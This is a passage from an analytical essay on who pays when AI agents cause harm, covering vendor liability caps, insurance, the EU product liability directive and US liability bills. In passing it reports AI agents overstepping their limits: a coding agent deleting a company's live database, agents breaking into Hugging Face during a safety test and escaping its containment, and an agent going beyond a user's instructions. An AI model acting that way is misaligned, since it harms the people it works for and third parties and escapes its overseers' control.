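Suppose, with invented figures, that PocketOS pays Cursor $200 a month and Railway $500 a month, and that the deletion costs it $60,000 in staff time, refunds and lost customers. Cursor's liability would be capped at $1,200 and Railway's at $6,000. Even if PocketOS proved that both companies were careless and collected the maximum from each, it would recover $7,200, or 12% of its loss. It would probably recover less, because the terms exclude most of these losses before the caps apply. A lawyer would also cost more than $7,200.

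PocketOS could try to avoid the liability caps by proving gross negligence, which Railway's enterprise agreement exempts from them. Many American courts also refuse to enforce liability limits in cases of gross negligence, whatever the contract provides. Crane could point out that Railway had safeguards on deletions made in its dashboard but not on those made by software, while it was promoting a new way for AI agents to connect to its platform. Railway would answer that the command carried a valid token, that programmers had relied on immediate execution for years, and that its off-site copies saved the data. Railway's conduct looks more like ordinary carelessness than gross negligence.

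The service guarantee wouldn't help much either. Railway promises enterprise customers 99.5% availability and credits them part or all of their monthly fee if it falls short. An outage of more than 36 hours in a 30-day month brings availability below 95% and earns a credit for the whole month. PocketOS was without its recent data for about two days, which would earn a $500 credit on the invented figures. But the credit only covers outages caused by defects in the service, and Railway could say that its service was running normally and carried out the instruction it received.

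The rental firms could claim their own losses from PocketOS, whose contracts may well contain similar limits. They could also sue Cursor and Railway for negligence, and those companies' liability caps would not apply because the rental firms never agreed to them. But such a claim would face the rule against negligence damages for purely financial loss, which also threatened Hugging Face's claim. If a rental firm sued Railway, PocketOS might have to pay, because the enterprise agreement requires customers to cover outside claims against Railway that result from the customer's negligence. A driver left without a car has a contract only with the rental firm.

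On these terms, PocketOS and its customers would bear nearly all the loss. This is partly reasonable, because PocketOS knew how much its data was worth and could have kept a daily copy with another provider for a modest sum. But it was much less able to prevent the deletion, since it didn't know what the token could do and couldn't change the model or Railway's software.

Railway probably acted because of the publicity. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, and within days Railway had recovered the data, delayed all deletions by 48 hours and promised to make its tokens clearer. By the end of that week, Tom's Hardware had seen no comparable response from Cursor or Anthropic. A company whose post drew fewer readers might have waited longer for help.

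### What a better contract could do

Crane ended the post with a list of demands, most of which could be written into contracts. A provider could promise tokens that cover only the current task, backups that survive the deletion of the original, and a deadline for telling customers whether it can recover their data. An agent vendor could promise that a person will confirm destructive actions by a method the agent cannot complete itself, such as a text message. Crane's last demand was that vendors stop using written instructions to the model as the only safeguard, because a model can fail to follow them.

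A contract can also make liability depend on who switched off a safeguard. Suppose Cursor accepted responsibility for up to $100,000 whenever its agent deleted live data without the required approval, unless the customer had turned the approval step off. Cursor would then have a reason to make the step work, and customers would have a reason to leave it on. OpenAI's copyright indemnity is similar in that it lapses if the customer disabled or ignored the relevant safety features. For deletions, both sides would need a reliable log of which settings were on and who approved what, or they would end up arguing about the settings.

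Buyers can also learn about an agent's error rate from the price of cover. If a vendor's agent causes a $60,000 loss once in every 10,000 customer-years, full cover costs $6 per customer per year. If it causes one every 500 customer-years, cover costs $120. A vendor that offered cover at $6 would be giving customers evidence that its error rate is low, because it would lose money if the true rate were much higher. With liability capped at six months of fees, buyers get no such evidence.

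Few small customers can get such terms. They have to accept the vendor's standard form or choose another vendor whose form is much the same. The vendor can also change the form later. Cursor's changes take effect as soon as it posts them, Anthropic's normally after 30 days, and those in Railway's enterprise agreement at the next renewal. Coase's argument that bargaining leads to the cheapest precaution doesn't apply to most of these customers, because they accept the terms without bargaining.

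The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, raised a related objection while the EU was drafting its AI Act. It opposed exempting the makers of general-purpose models because the burden would then fall on smaller companies that build on those models and cannot fix their flaws. The same argument applies equally to a contract that leaves a ten-person company responsible for a model's judgement. Some bills in Congress would stop developers from shifting liability this way.

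The vendors defend the liability limits in their contracts. Cursor states that it would not offer the service on these terms without them, and Anthropic calls them an essential part of the bargain. A vendor charging $200 a month doesn't know whether its agent is working on a hobby website or a hospital's records, and unlimited liability would force it to charge both customers for the hospital's risk. This justifies some cap, but not one as low as $100, or one that stays the same when the vendor's own safeguard has failed.

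### Insurers as private regulators

A company like PocketOS that can't recover such losses from vendors can buy insurance against them. The insurer then has a financial reason to care how the agent works. It can charge more for agents that act without approval, refuse to cover some uses, and require an audit before it sells a policy. If approval steps cut the premium from $10,000 to $6,000 a year, a company will adopt them whenever they cost less than $4,000 a year, even if no law requires them. American fire insurers did something similar in the 1890s when they backed Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical products.

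Many insurers have moved to limit what they cover. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest one for general liability policies, which most businesses hold, removes cover for injuries, property damage, and defamation and similar harms that arise from generative AI. A narrower one removes cover only for defamation and similar harms. Either exclusion might leave a shop uninsured if its AI agent published a false accusation about a customer.

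These exclusions would have made little difference to PocketOS. General liability policies pay when somebody else claims against the policyholder for injury or physical damage, and the standard wording already excludes lost electronic data. PocketOS would have needed a cyber policy for its own losses and professional liability cover for claims by the rental firms. Professional liability cover is shrinking in places too. The American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion for its professional liability policies that applies to almost any use of AI. Companies whose policies don't mention AI may learn whether they are covered only after they claim.

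In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover through the Lloyd's of London market for losses caused when an AI tool performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, the policy might pay for the resulting losses, but a single wrong answer would not necessarily be enough. Such a policy suits gradual deterioration better than the PocketOS deletion, where an agent with no known decline in performance made one very bad decision.

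The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also launched in 2025, ties insurance to a standard for agents called AIUC-1. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. A vendor that wants a certificate undergoes an independent audit and regular technical testing, and the results help insurers decide on cover and price. The standard considers whether an agent can use its tools unsafely, which is relevant to PocketOS. An auditor could give Cursor a database and a powerful token, and see what it did when a credential failed.

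Such a test might well have found the weakness in Cursor, but it would have missed the lack of a delay in Railway's system and the token in PocketOS's files, because those belonged to other companies. An insurer therefore needs to know more about a customer like PocketOS than whether its agent is certified.

### Why agents are hard to insure

Insurers set premiums from past losses, but agents have a short history, and even a single loss can be hard to measure. In the PocketOS case, an insurer would have recorded three months of missing bookings on Saturday, but only a weekend of disruption by Monday. If Railway had found no off-site copy, the same nine-second deletion might have cost many times as much. Vendors also replace their models every few months, so an insurer that worked out how often Opus 4.6 deleted the wrong thing would soon have to repeat the work for a new model.

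Insurers also have difficulty with losses that occur together, which can have causes other than a shared AI model. In October 2026 intruders may have reached passwords and keys that Railway's customers had stored with it. *Railway's security incident* (Datta, 2026) reports that the company cancelled older access tokens across its platform and that its early analysis suggested only some customers were affected. No AI agent is known to have caused the breach, but it shows how dependence on one supplier can turn a single failure into many claims. An insurer whose clients all use the same cloud provider and coding agent has much less varied risks than one would expect with 1,000 clients. It can limit how many customers of one supplier it insures, or cap what it pays for a single event, but a cap leaves clients short when they most need the money.

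Insurance can also make people less careful, a problem that economists call moral hazard. Suppose a company has a 1-in-50 chance each year of losing $100,000 to a deletion, and a separate daily backup that costs $1,000 a year would remove the risk. Without insurance, the backup is worth buying because it prevents an average loss of $2,000 a year. With full insurance at a fixed premium, the company saves nothing by buying it. The insurer could add a deductible, but it would have to exceed $50,000 before the backup was worth its cost, and few customers want a policy that leaves them with half the loss. A better approach is for the insurer to require the backup and check that it exists. Audits are therefore central to the idea of insurers as regulators, and an insurer that skips them to win customers may leave agents less safe than they were without insurance.

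The vendors' contracts also weaken insurance by limiting what an insurer can recover. An insurer that has paid a client's claim can normally take over the client's right to sue whoever caused the loss, but the limits in the client's contracts still apply. If PocketOS's insurer paid out $60,000 and then sued Cursor and Railway, it could expect to recover at most $7,200 because of the same caps. The insurer would therefore put most of its pressure on PocketOS, by demanding better backups and access tokens with narrower permissions, and very little on Anthropic or Cursor. Those two companies owe so little under their contracts that deletions like this one give them hardly any reason to buy insurance themselves.

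An insurer with many clients has more influence over a cloud provider than any one client does. It could refuse to cover companies that give agents access to a provider without delayed deletion, and a provider that began losing customers might change its software before anyone posted about a deletion. That depends on enough companies buying insurance. Companies with too few assets to pay damages have less reason to buy it, which is why some proposals would make it compulsory. Most policies also pay only when the policyholder is legally liable, so they do little for a stranger such as the person on the gym waitlist unless the law makes someone liable to that person.

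## Treating agents as products: the EU directive and the AI LEAD Act

PocketOS could claim little because its contracts set what its suppliers would owe. Legislators can override such contracts by treating an agent as a product and holding its maker liable for defects, regardless of the terms of service. The EU has adopted such a law, and two American senators have proposed another.

### What the EU directive covers

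The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law that left the status of software uncertain. Under the directive, manufacturers are strictly liable for harm from a defective product, and software, including AI systems, counts as a product whether customers install it or use it through the cloud. An agent sold by subscription therefore qualifies. Information alone is not a product, so a chatbot's bad advice might fall outside the directive. But an agent that deletes files causes damage by running, which is the kind of damage the directive is meant to cover.

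The directive applies to companies through national laws, which all 27 member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three states that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), which brings the total to at least four. In a country that misses the deadline, victims will mostly have to rely on older national law, because one private party cannot normally sue another on the basis of a directive alone.

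The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December. An agent already on sale stays under the old law, though a big enough update may make it count as a new product.

Several companies can count as the manufacturer of one agent. Anyone who develops a product or sells it under their own name is a manufacturer, so a deployer that puts its brand on an agent running on Claude would be one. Anthropic would probably be the maker of a component, and would also be liable if a defect in Claude made the agent defective. If both are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from either company, and the two can settle the split between themselves. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and any authorised representative in the EU are also liable. A company that substantially modifies a product without the original maker's involvement, and then supplies it, also becomes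 a manufacturer.

The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity. The volunteers behind an agent program like OpenClaw might therefore not be liable, unless they charge for it or collect personal data for purposes such as advertising. A company that builds free software into a commercial product is liable for flaws in that software.

### How a victim proves a defect

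A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public at large is entitled to expect. Courts must consider its foreseeable use and misuse, what other products it will connect to, and whether it can keep learning after sale. A warning does not make a dangerous product safe. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

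Makers of ordinary goods can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they sold the product. Software makers cannot use this defence for defects in software they still control, and being able to send updates counts as control. The maker of a cloud agent can send updates for as long as the service runs, so it cannot use the defence even for a flaw that develops in the agent's second year. If learning changes the agent so much that it creates new hazards, the agent legally counts as a new product, and the ten-year limit on claims starts again.

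The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A victim who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The court can require the defendant to present technical records in a form that people can understand, while protecting trade secrets. If the defendant refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

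The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the product is defective, the court presumes that the defect caused any damage of the kind such defects typically cause. If the case is so complex that proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, the victim need only show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage. The directive names machine learning as an example of such complexity, and victims do not have to explain how the AI system works. Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions.

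Disclosure is of limited use when a company kept no log of what its agent did, because it has none to hand over. The missing log helps the victim only if another law required the company to keep one.

### Fifteen years of family photographs

Suppose a father in Munich subscribes in January 2027 to a new German agent that runs on an American model. He asks it to free up space on the family laptop, and it permanently deletes 15 years of photographs that he had not backed up.

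Under the directive, the agent is a product and the company that sells it is a manufacturer. The directive also covers the loss of the photographs, because it applies to the destruction of data that people do not use for work. People would expect a tidying agent to ask before destroying files like these, so the court would probably find a defect, or presume one from an obvious malfunction. A clause capping the company's liability at six months of fees would not protect it, since neither contracts nor national laws may limit what it owes the victim.

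The company could still argue that the father was careless in keeping no backup or in switching off an approval step, which might reduce the award. It could also try the development risk defence, under which a manufacturer is not liable if even the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Reed Smith explains that Germany keeps this defence for software, while Finland excludes it. After the PocketOS deletion, a company would struggle to argue that nobody could have known agents delete the wrong things. It might reply that nobody could have discovered the particular chain of reasoning that led to this deletion, and the directive does not define how specific the undiscoverable defect must be.

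The father may receive little compensation. If a specialist recovers the photographs for €900, he can claim €900. If nobody can recover them, the harm is worse but he could receive less, because the photographs had no market price and his financial loss may be close to zero. The directive leaves compensation for distress to national law. He could not claim under the directive for any client records in the deleted folder, because it excludes data that people use even partly for work.

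It also excludes purely financial losses, discrimination and breaches of privacy. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a firm selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. It gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Neither the buyer of the unwanted plane ticket nor PocketOS would receive compensation.

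### A company hacked during a test

The directive would not have helped Hugging Face even if OpenAI's agents had broken in after the new rules took effect. Only natural persons can claim compensation under it, and Hugging Face is a company. A claim would also have failed to fit the directive because the data was for professional use and most of the loss was staff time and money.

OpenAI would also have had a defence, because it was still testing these models. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. However, the directive treats companies that develop products for their own use as manufacturers, and it defines "putting into service" as the first commercial use in the EU of a product not yet on the market. A lawyer could therefore argue that a company testing an agent in a Paris office has put it into service. That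 argument stretches the wording, and it would only help a person who had suffered a kind of harm the directive covers, such as somebody whose private files the agents had destroyed.

### The liability directive that the EU dropped

The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022 to help victims who sue for carelessness. The proposal covered claims against both providers and users of AI, according to Verfassungsblog (2025), so it could have applied to a careless deployer whose agent had no defect.

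Under the proposal, courts could have ordered AI companies to disclose evidence, and could have presumed that a defendant's carelessness caused an AI system's output. The victim would first have had to show that the defendant broke a duty of care meant to prevent that kind of damage, that this breach had probably influenced the output, and that the output led to the damage. Hugging Face could have used this presumption to link OpenAI's weak monitoring to the agents' decision to attack. It would still have had to prove that the monitoring was careless, and the proposal offered nothing to victims of accidents in which nobody was careless.

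In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would drop the proposal, citing "No foreseeable agreement", as IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* records. Axel Voss, the German conservative who was steering the proposal through the European Parliament, blamed industry lobbying. But Parliament's own Internal Market Committee also opposed the proposal, rejecting it in May by 32 votes to 15 and calling it premature, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. The Commission formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025, which left claims based on carelessness to 27 different national laws.

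The incidents of 2026 reopened the argument. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that several members of Parliament now see gaps in the law, because neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when large companies run risky experiments. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the EU's AI Act, points out that its fines do not compensate victims. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in a debate on 22 October, the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak asked for a liability law that also covers testing and development. This would go further than reviving the old text, and coverage of testing and development matters most for a victim like Hugging Face.

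*European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament that national governments had been very reluctant and nobody expected a deal soon. He added that the AI Act and the product directive already address some of the same issues. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, argued that Europe has enough rules and that its developers are falling behind American and Chinese competitors.

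Kokalari's worry about cost deserves weight, since the proposed directive would also have made it easier to sue small European firms that deploy agents. But without it, those firms are still liable for carelessness under 27 sets of national rules, which Voss had argued the directive would bring together. The claim that existing rules suffice is weaker. The product directive does not cover harm to companies, damage to professional data or purely financial loss, which together account for most of the damage in the Hugging Face and PocketOS incidents.

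### The AI LEAD Act

The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, takes a broader view of harm. It includes financial and reputational injury and emotional distress. A victim could sue a developer in federal court on any of four grounds:

- the developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the AI system;
- it failed to take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings;
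- it made a specific promise about the system, which the system did not keep;
- it sold or distributed the system in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition.

The fourth ground is strict liability, and the victim needs no contract with the developer.

Deployers are usually not liable under the bill. They are liable as developers if they substantially modify the system or deliberately misuse it. They are also liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and can then try to recover the money from that developer. If the developer is in court and able to pay, the judge must release a deployer that did not substantially modify or deliberately misuse the system. Making deployers liable for an absent or insolvent developer gives the victim somebody to sue, but it could produce harsh results, because the bill counts anyone who uses an AI system as a deployer,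 even for personal purposes. If the volunteers who developed an open-source agent had no money and the model's developer was not at fault, a user like Andrew, who only wanted a gym class, could owe everything the volunteers would have owed.

The bill would make contract terms unenforceable if they waive a victim's rights, rule out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability. Cursor's ban on group lawsuits would probably be unenforceable. A judge would have to decide whether Cursor's cap on damages is reasonable, whereas the EU directive allows no cap.

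It is less clear that PocketOS could sue under the AI LEAD Act. The bill refers to harm to businesses and defines claimants to include corporations, but the section that creates the right to sue lists only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general.

| Harm | EU directive | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| Family photographs | Covered, though the award may be small | Probably covered |
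| Unwanted plane ticket | Excluded as purely financial | Covered as financial injury |
| PocketOS database | Excluded as professional data | Covered, if a company can sue |
| Hugging Face breach | Excluded for several reasons | Doubtful: a company, and models not yet on sale |
| Lost place on the gym waitlist | Excluded | Only if it cost the person money |

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill would apply to any lawsuit begun after it becomes law, even if the harm happened earlier. Congress has not passed it. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the bill's supporters will probably have to reintroduce it.

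### What counts as a defect in an agent that usually works

A court can identify a cracked kettle as defective by comparing it with others from the same factory. That comparison does not work for an agent, because every customer uses the same model. In the plane ticket example, the same model makes the 4,999 correct purchases and the wrong one.

A court could treat the one bad purchase like the one cracked kettle, as a departure from what the maker intended. The maker would then pay for every mistake, much as an insurer would. The court could instead treat the error rate as part of the design, in which case the agent is defective only if one mistake in 5,000 is too many. The AI LEAD Act is closer to the second view, since it defines design to include training, testing and "unexpected skills or behaviors". The EU directive has no separate category for design defects, and its rule on obvious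 malfunctions lets a court start from the single bad purchase.

Public expectations do not settle the matter either. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong folder once in 100,000 jobs and a human assistant does so once in 10,000. A court might find that the agent is safer than anyone could reasonably expect, or that people expect software never to delete the wrong folder. According to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), court decisions are expected to take some time to clarify the new rules.

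Under the AI LEAD Act, a victim who blames the design must normally prove that a reasonable alternative existed when the developer sold or distributed the system and would have reduced the risk. An engineer can test a different kettle handle by fitting it and measuring its temperature, but testing an alternative design for a model may require a different training run, which the victim cannot carry out and which might make the agent worse at something else.

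Even with both versions available, comparing how often they make rare errors is expensive. Suppose the victim's expert thinks better training would have halved the error rate, from one in 5,000 purchases to one in 10,000. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the expert would need to run each version about 235,000 times, expecting roughly 47 errors from one and 24 from the other. At a hypothetical 50 cents a run, the test would cost about $235,000, in a dispute over a $1,200 ticket. The result would show only an even chance that better training would have prevented this particular purchase, and courts normally require more than an even chance.

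The bill softens the requirement in two ways. Victims need not show an alternative design if the product's design was "manifestly unreasonable", and a court may infer a defect when the accident is the kind that defects ordinarily cause.

Victims will usually have a stronger claim if they blame a missing safeguard rather than the model's judgement. A confirmation prompt or an undo button works much the same way every time, and a competitor may already sell an agent that has one. The PocketOS case would not have required 235,000 test runs, because Railway's own dashboard already had the missing delay.

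That approach fails when the agent had every reasonable safeguard and still caused harm. The fourth ground should help in such cases because it applies regardless of how careful the developer was, but the victim must still show that the agent was unreasonably dangerous. The bill requires an alternative design from anyone who claims that a product is "unreasonably dangerous because of a defective design". This requirement is attached to the first ground, on careless design, but a court could easily apply it to the fourth as well.

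## Liability without fault for frontier developers: the ARCH, CLAIM and SAFE AI bills

A victim who brings a product defect claim over an AI agent loses if the agent had every reasonable safeguard and the court finds no defect. Three American proposals from 2026, none of which is law, would make developers liable without fault, so some of these victims could recover anyway. The ARCH Act is a model bill that a campaign group wrote for state legislatures. The CLAIM Act and the SAFE AI Act are discussion drafts in Congress, which their sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill.

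### The ARCH Act

American courts already apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas. According to Lawfare, judges weigh several factors, including the size of the risk. Under the older version of the test, they also consider whether the activity's value to the community outweighs the danger, which helps explain why Ryan Calo doubts that courts would extend strict liability to AI makers.

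The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, would declare that developing, training and releasing a frontier AI model is abnormally dangerous, rather than leaving that decision to judges. A frontier developer would owe damages for any catastrophe its model caused, even if the developer had been careful, and could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

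The harm must reach at least one of four thresholds:

- 100 or more deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of other assets on which the state's security, economy, health or safety depends;
- more than $1 billion in property damage within 12 months.

Deaths and injuries count toward the threshold whether they come from a single event or add up over 12 months across all of one developer's models. A medical agent that gave fatal advice to one patient at a time could therefore meet it. But the developer would owe nothing under the Act until the 100th death, when it would become liable for all 100. The first patient's family could not use the Act until then, and the families might not know about one another.

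A company counts as a frontier developer if it has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The bill puts the figure in brackets, so each state could choose its own. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about 290 days on 10,000 chips that each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second. The model must work across at least two areas of human thinking, such as language and planning, and be capable of causing a catastrophe. A model that has caused one meets the second condition, so most disputes would be about the computing test. A company that built an equally dangerous model with less computing would not count as a frontier developer.

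Several frontier developers may have contributed to one model, for example when one company trains it and another retrains it. Victims could then recover their full losses from either company. Suppose the losses total $2 billion, and the company that retrained the model is responsible for 60% of them but has only $200 million. The original developer would pay the remaining $1.8 billion, although its own share was $800 million.

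The Act exempts deployers, users, resellers, cloud providers, universities, and companies that build agents on someone else's model, unless they are also frontier developers of that model or such a developer controls them. Victims could still sue the exempt parties under other laws, such as negligence.

The bill also overrides contracts. A developer could not rely on an arbitration clause or a liability cap, and could not make a customer reimburse it unless that customer was also a frontier developer. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues in a one-page case for the bill that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can do little to test or fix the model. Anthropic's and Cursor's standard terms support this argument. But the ban on reimbursement applies to any contract in which someone other than a frontier developer promises to cover a frontier developer's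 liability under the Act. Read literally, that includes an insurance policy. The drafters probably did not intend this, and a state that adopted the bill would need to add an exception for insurers.

### The two drafts in Congress

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained on 30 July that an AI model had broken into real companies during a safety test for the second time that month, according to WestfordCAT's *Trahan urges Congress to approve the FRONTIER Act after AI security breaches* (2026). On 7 October she released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which is meant to hold developers accountable for harms their agents cause, according to the headline of a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

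Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties, such as the person on the gym waitlist, to sue developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. That goes further than Hawley and Murphy's hacking bill, which would not hold developers liable if they had reasonable safeguards.

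The CLAIM Act's effect would depend on how it defines harm. Third parties who are physically injured can already sue for negligence, so for them the draft would mainly remove the need to prove carelessness. If the draft also covered purely financial loss, it would give victims a claim that many courts now reject.

The SAFE AI Act is a draft mostly about government oversight of AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Lack of human intent is an obstacle under the current hacking law, but under the draft it would be part of what makes the developer liable.

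It is unclear whose intention the word "unintended" refers to. If a criminal tells an agent to attack a hospital, the criminal intends the attack but the developer does not. The developer would therefore be liable for its customers' deliberate misuse if courts considered the developer's intention, whereas the provision would cover only agents that go beyond their instructions, as Andrew's did, if courts considered the user's. The buyer of the unwanted plane ticket would probably get nothing on either reading, because a user is not a third party.

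| | ARCH Act | CLAIM Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A catastrophe above one of four thresholds | Harm caused by an AI agent | A model's unintended action |
| Claimant | Anyone who suffers the catastrophic harm | Third parties | Third parties |
| Defendant | Every frontier developer that contributed to the model | The agent's developer | The model's developer |
| Defences | Care and the model's autonomy don't count | Reasonable care doesn't count | Lack of intent doesn't count |
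| Open-weight models | Liable for foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release | Depends on whether releasing a model makes a company the developer of agents built on it | Depends on whether the original developer answers for versions that others have altered |

### The Hugging Face breach under each bill

The ARCH Act fits the breach better than product liability law in one respect. It covers developing and training a model as well as releasing it, so OpenAI could not have avoided liability by arguing that its models were still in testing. But the harm was much too small for the act to apply. Nobody died, and access to some internal datasets and credentials is nowhere near $1 billion in property damage. Hugging Face's lawyers might have argued that its platform is critical infrastructure because the AI industry depends on it, but the agents did not significantly disrupt it. If the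 same agents had shut down a power grid, OpenAI would have been liable however careful it had been.

The Future of Life Institute has also written a companion bill for states, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), which would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It might cover smaller harms than the ARCH Act would, but the dispute would again be about whether the model was defective.

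The CLAIM Act is meant for victims like Hugging Face. Hugging Face had no contract covering the test, and OpenAI has admitted that its agents carried out the attack. Without a defence of reasonable care, OpenAI could not have avoided liability by arguing that it had isolated the test environment. Hugging Face would still have needed the Act's final text to let companies bring claims, cover the cost of staff time and forensic work, and treat agents in testing the same as agents on sale.

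The SAFE AI Act's wording also fits this case, because OpenAI did not ask for the break-in and Hugging Face was a third party. Under both drafts, the parties would probably have disputed mainly the size of the loss, since OpenAI could not have avoided liability by showing good monitoring. Hugging Face would not have had to prove what a reasonable company should have done to contain 1,200 agents.

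### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a Houston law professor, has argued for several years that AI developers should face strict liability. *Your AI Breaks It?* starts with someone struck by rubble from a dynamite blast and someone whose neighbour's pet tiger bit off their hand. Both can claim compensation even if the blaster or the tiger's owner was careful, because these activities are uncommon and carry large risks to others even when done well. Weil thinks building frontier AI belongs in the same category.

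The argument for liability without fault rests on a gap in negligence law. Weil explains that developers are currently liable only if they fail to take well-established precautions that the victim can prove would have prevented the harm. This rule works when a developer leaves out a confirmation prompt, but it works badly for a danger that nobody yet knows how to prevent, because a developer that copies its competitors' inadequate methods has not ignored any established precaution.

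Suppose a developer could delay a release for six months and spend $100 million on research that would lower expected harm by $300 million. If no other company does such research, a court is unlikely to find the developer negligent for skipping it. Under strict liability, the developer would save $300 million in expected damages by spending the $100 million, provided it could pay those damages.

The comparison with dynamite is limited because every blast is dangerous, while most uses of a model are harmless. Herbosch thinks today's agents are closer to ordinary products. Weil's argument is more convincing for training and testing models that can hack than for using an agent to book haircuts. Few companies train frontier models, so training is uncommon in the way the rule requires, even though using the models is common.

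### Punitive damages for near misses

Strict liability is a weaker deterrent when a disaster would cost more than the developer owns. The ARCH Act does not address this problem. Developers need not hold insurance or minimum assets, and the civil penalties the state attorney general could seek would add to the debts of a company that was already bankrupt.

Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for three legal changes to make AI companies accountable for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Weil's 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a way to make them pay for part of the catastrophic risk in advance. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that existing tort law does too little to deter very large harms but rejects the view that tort law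 cannot deter them.

Weil's proposal uses punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, usually to punish malice or recklessness. It would allow them even without malice or recklessness when a smaller accident shows that the developer had also risked a disaster it could never pay for. The amount would reflect the disaster that might have happened.

The firm in the earlier example has $5 billion in assets and a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion in harm. It can ignore $45 billion of that harm, or an average of $45 million a year. Suppose the same weakness in its agents also creates a 1-in-20 chance each year of a smaller, $10 million accident. If a court added $900 million in punitive damages for each smaller accident, the firm would expect to pay an extra $45 million a year ($900 million ÷ 20), and it has enough money to pay each award. A precaution that cost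 $20 million a year and removed the risk of disaster would then be worth buying, because the firm would no longer face the punitive damages or the loss of its assets.

The Hugging Face breach is the kind of accident that could lead to such an award. The company's losses were modest, but a court could have considered the harm that agents escaping from a hacking test might have done to a hospital or a bank.

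The size of the award depends on a probability that no court can measure well. If the true chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000, the right award would be $90 million instead of $900 million, and expert witnesses could easily disagree about that chance by a factor of ten. A developer that might owe $900 million for a $10 million accident would also have a strong reason to hide the accident or settle quietly. The proposal has no effect on a danger that gives no warning, because courts can award these damages only after a smaller accident.

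The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in this example is 90 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit. These limits would still apply if a legislature dropped the requirement of malice. The yearly tax on risk that Shavell suggested would avoid them and would not depend on an accident happening first.

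The ARCH Act is also a poor fit for Weil's proposal, because the Act applies only after a catastrophe. Weil would make developers pay earlier, when smaller accidents happen. A state that wanted both would need to apply strict liability to accidents well below the Act's thresholds.

### Control over what customers do

Developers can object that they do not choose what deployers and users do with a model. For example, if a chain of mistakes like the one at PocketOS disabled a hospital network, the ARCH Act would make Anthropic liable and exempt Cursor, Railway and the customer.

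Supporters can reply that the developer still has the most influence over how the model behaves, and can refuse risky customers or charge them more. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* asks whether users, including individuals and small businesses with little technical knowledge, should bear all the risk from mistakes they could not have expected. A dentist who uses a booking agent surely should not have to bear all of that risk.

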